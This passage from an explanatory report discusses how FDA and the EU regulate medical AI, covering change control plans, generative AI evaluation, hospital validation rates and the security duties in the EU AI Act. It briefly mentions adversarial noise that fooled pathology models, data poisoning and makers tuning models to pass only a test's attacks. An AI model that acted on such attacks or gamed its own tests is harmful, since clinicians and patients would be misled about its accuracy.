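Retraining can repair a model, but it can also introduce new faults, so a maker may need a new FDA review before changing a device. A predetermined change control plan is one way to avoid repeated reviews. The plan describes future changes, and FDA authorises it along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains FDA's final recommendations.

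In principle, a maker could use such a plan to fine-tune a model at each hospital or retrain it when a new scanner arrives. A plan can only cover changes the maker foresaw, so it is less useful after an unexpected attack.

Generative models are harder to fit into this system because they accept almost any question and can give different answers to the same one. The underlying language model's supplier may also change it after the medical product is on sale. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate generative models. Its discussion paper is not guidance and imposes no new requirements (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*).

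FDA is considering a two-stage test modelled on how doctors qualify. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the first stage would use benchmarks for medical knowledge, safety, communication and the ability to generalise. The second would check the product under clinical conditions, which, depending on the risk, could involve running it silently, having clinicians review its answers or a clinical study.

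The second stage will probably matter more for chatbots that advise patients. In the Oxford experiment, neither exam scores nor tests with simulated patients reliably predicted how well real people did when using a chatbot. A communication benchmark might predict this better, but FDA would need evidence from real users to know.

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). The monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review a sample of answers. Patients would get useful products sooner under this approach, but the first patients would bear more of the risk, and a sample of answers may miss rare or deliberate misuse. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments with competing views.

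### What hospitals can find out

Hospitals can read FDA's public summary of a device to learn how its maker tested it, but many summaries give little detail. Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Network Open*, examined the summaries of 903 AI devices. About 56% reported a clinical performance study, while 24% stated that the maker had not done one. Among the devices with a reported study, only 8% had a prospective study, 29% had results by sex and 23% had results by age group.

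FDA sees more than it publishes, so a missing result does not prove that the maker never did the analysis. But a hospital can't use evidence it can't see. In its draft, FDA recommends fuller summaries, an improvement that would take makers little extra work because they should already have the information.

A separate federal rule covers some of the predictive models that health-record companies supply. From January 2025, it required certified record systems to let users see details of a model, such as its training data and any external validation. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements.

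Many hospitals do not fill the gap with their own tests. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Wealthier hospitals were more likely to do these tests. The survey did not measure how good the tests were, and a test like the whole-stay analysis of Epic's first sepsis model could have given a hospital false confidence. Wong and colleagues also observe that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally.

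### The European rules

The European Union regulates medical AI through both its device rules and its AI Act. An AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body, called a notified body, to assess it. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The notified body checks the Act's requirements as part of its ordinary device assessment, so the maker does not need a separate approval.

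Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Makers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

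Article 15 is a stronger legal basis for attack testing than the American draft, because it is binding and names the attacks. But the words "appropriate" and "where appropriate" leave much to interpretation, and the article sets no test or pass mark. Technical standards and notified bodies will largely determine what makers have to do.

The article is also aimed at unauthorised outsiders. It would not obviously cover a company that corrupts its own product, as Practice Fusion did with its opioid alerts, or a patient who lies to a chatbot they are allowed to use.

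Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires makers to take account of a system's intended geographical and clinical setting when they choose data. It does not set a minimum number of hospitals that the data must come from. A hospital in Portugal could therefore use a model developed in Germany that was never tested in Portugal, if the maker can justify its data as suitable.

The 2026 amendments delayed these requirements for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The existing device rules already require clinical evidence and basic software security. The European Commission has also proposed revising the device rules so that the AI Act's requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

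### Should these tests be compulsory?

The best argument for requiring makers to test their devices at several sites is that many hospitals, including small ones without enough patients or staff, can't run adequate tests themselves. One good study by the maker helps every buyer and can reveal faults such as the first Epic model's poor ranking of patients.

The main argument against requiring tests in hospitals is cost. The maker has to find hospitals, get permission to use records and pay experts to establish the correct diagnoses. A large company can spread this cost over hundreds of customers, but a small one with a product for a rare disease may not be able to. If the rule favoured large academic hospitals as test sites, small hospitals could pay higher prices for evidence with little relevance to their own patients.

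If every update needed a new study, patients might have to wait for a known fault to be repaired. A manufacturer could reduce the delay by testing each new version on a maintained set of data from several hospitals, using a method fixed in a change control plan. The data would gradually go out of date, so the manufacturer would have to replace some of it regularly.

Attack testing is often much cheaper because it can use existing images. The noise pattern that fooled several pathology models took about 13 minutes to compute. Cost is therefore a weak reason to skip a basic test, although a serious attempt to get around a product's defences takes skilled people and more time.

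A better objection is that passing a standard attack test may mean little, because makers could train their models to resist only the attacks in the test. That training could also make the models less accurate on ordinary scans. Regulators could limit this loss of accuracy by requiring makers to report accuracy with and without an attack, and by not setting one pass mark for every device. They could reserve stricter tests for products that act without human review or whose inputs come from someone with a reason to cheat. Utah's waiver for Doctronic shows that such products can reach patients before regulators have settled on a test.
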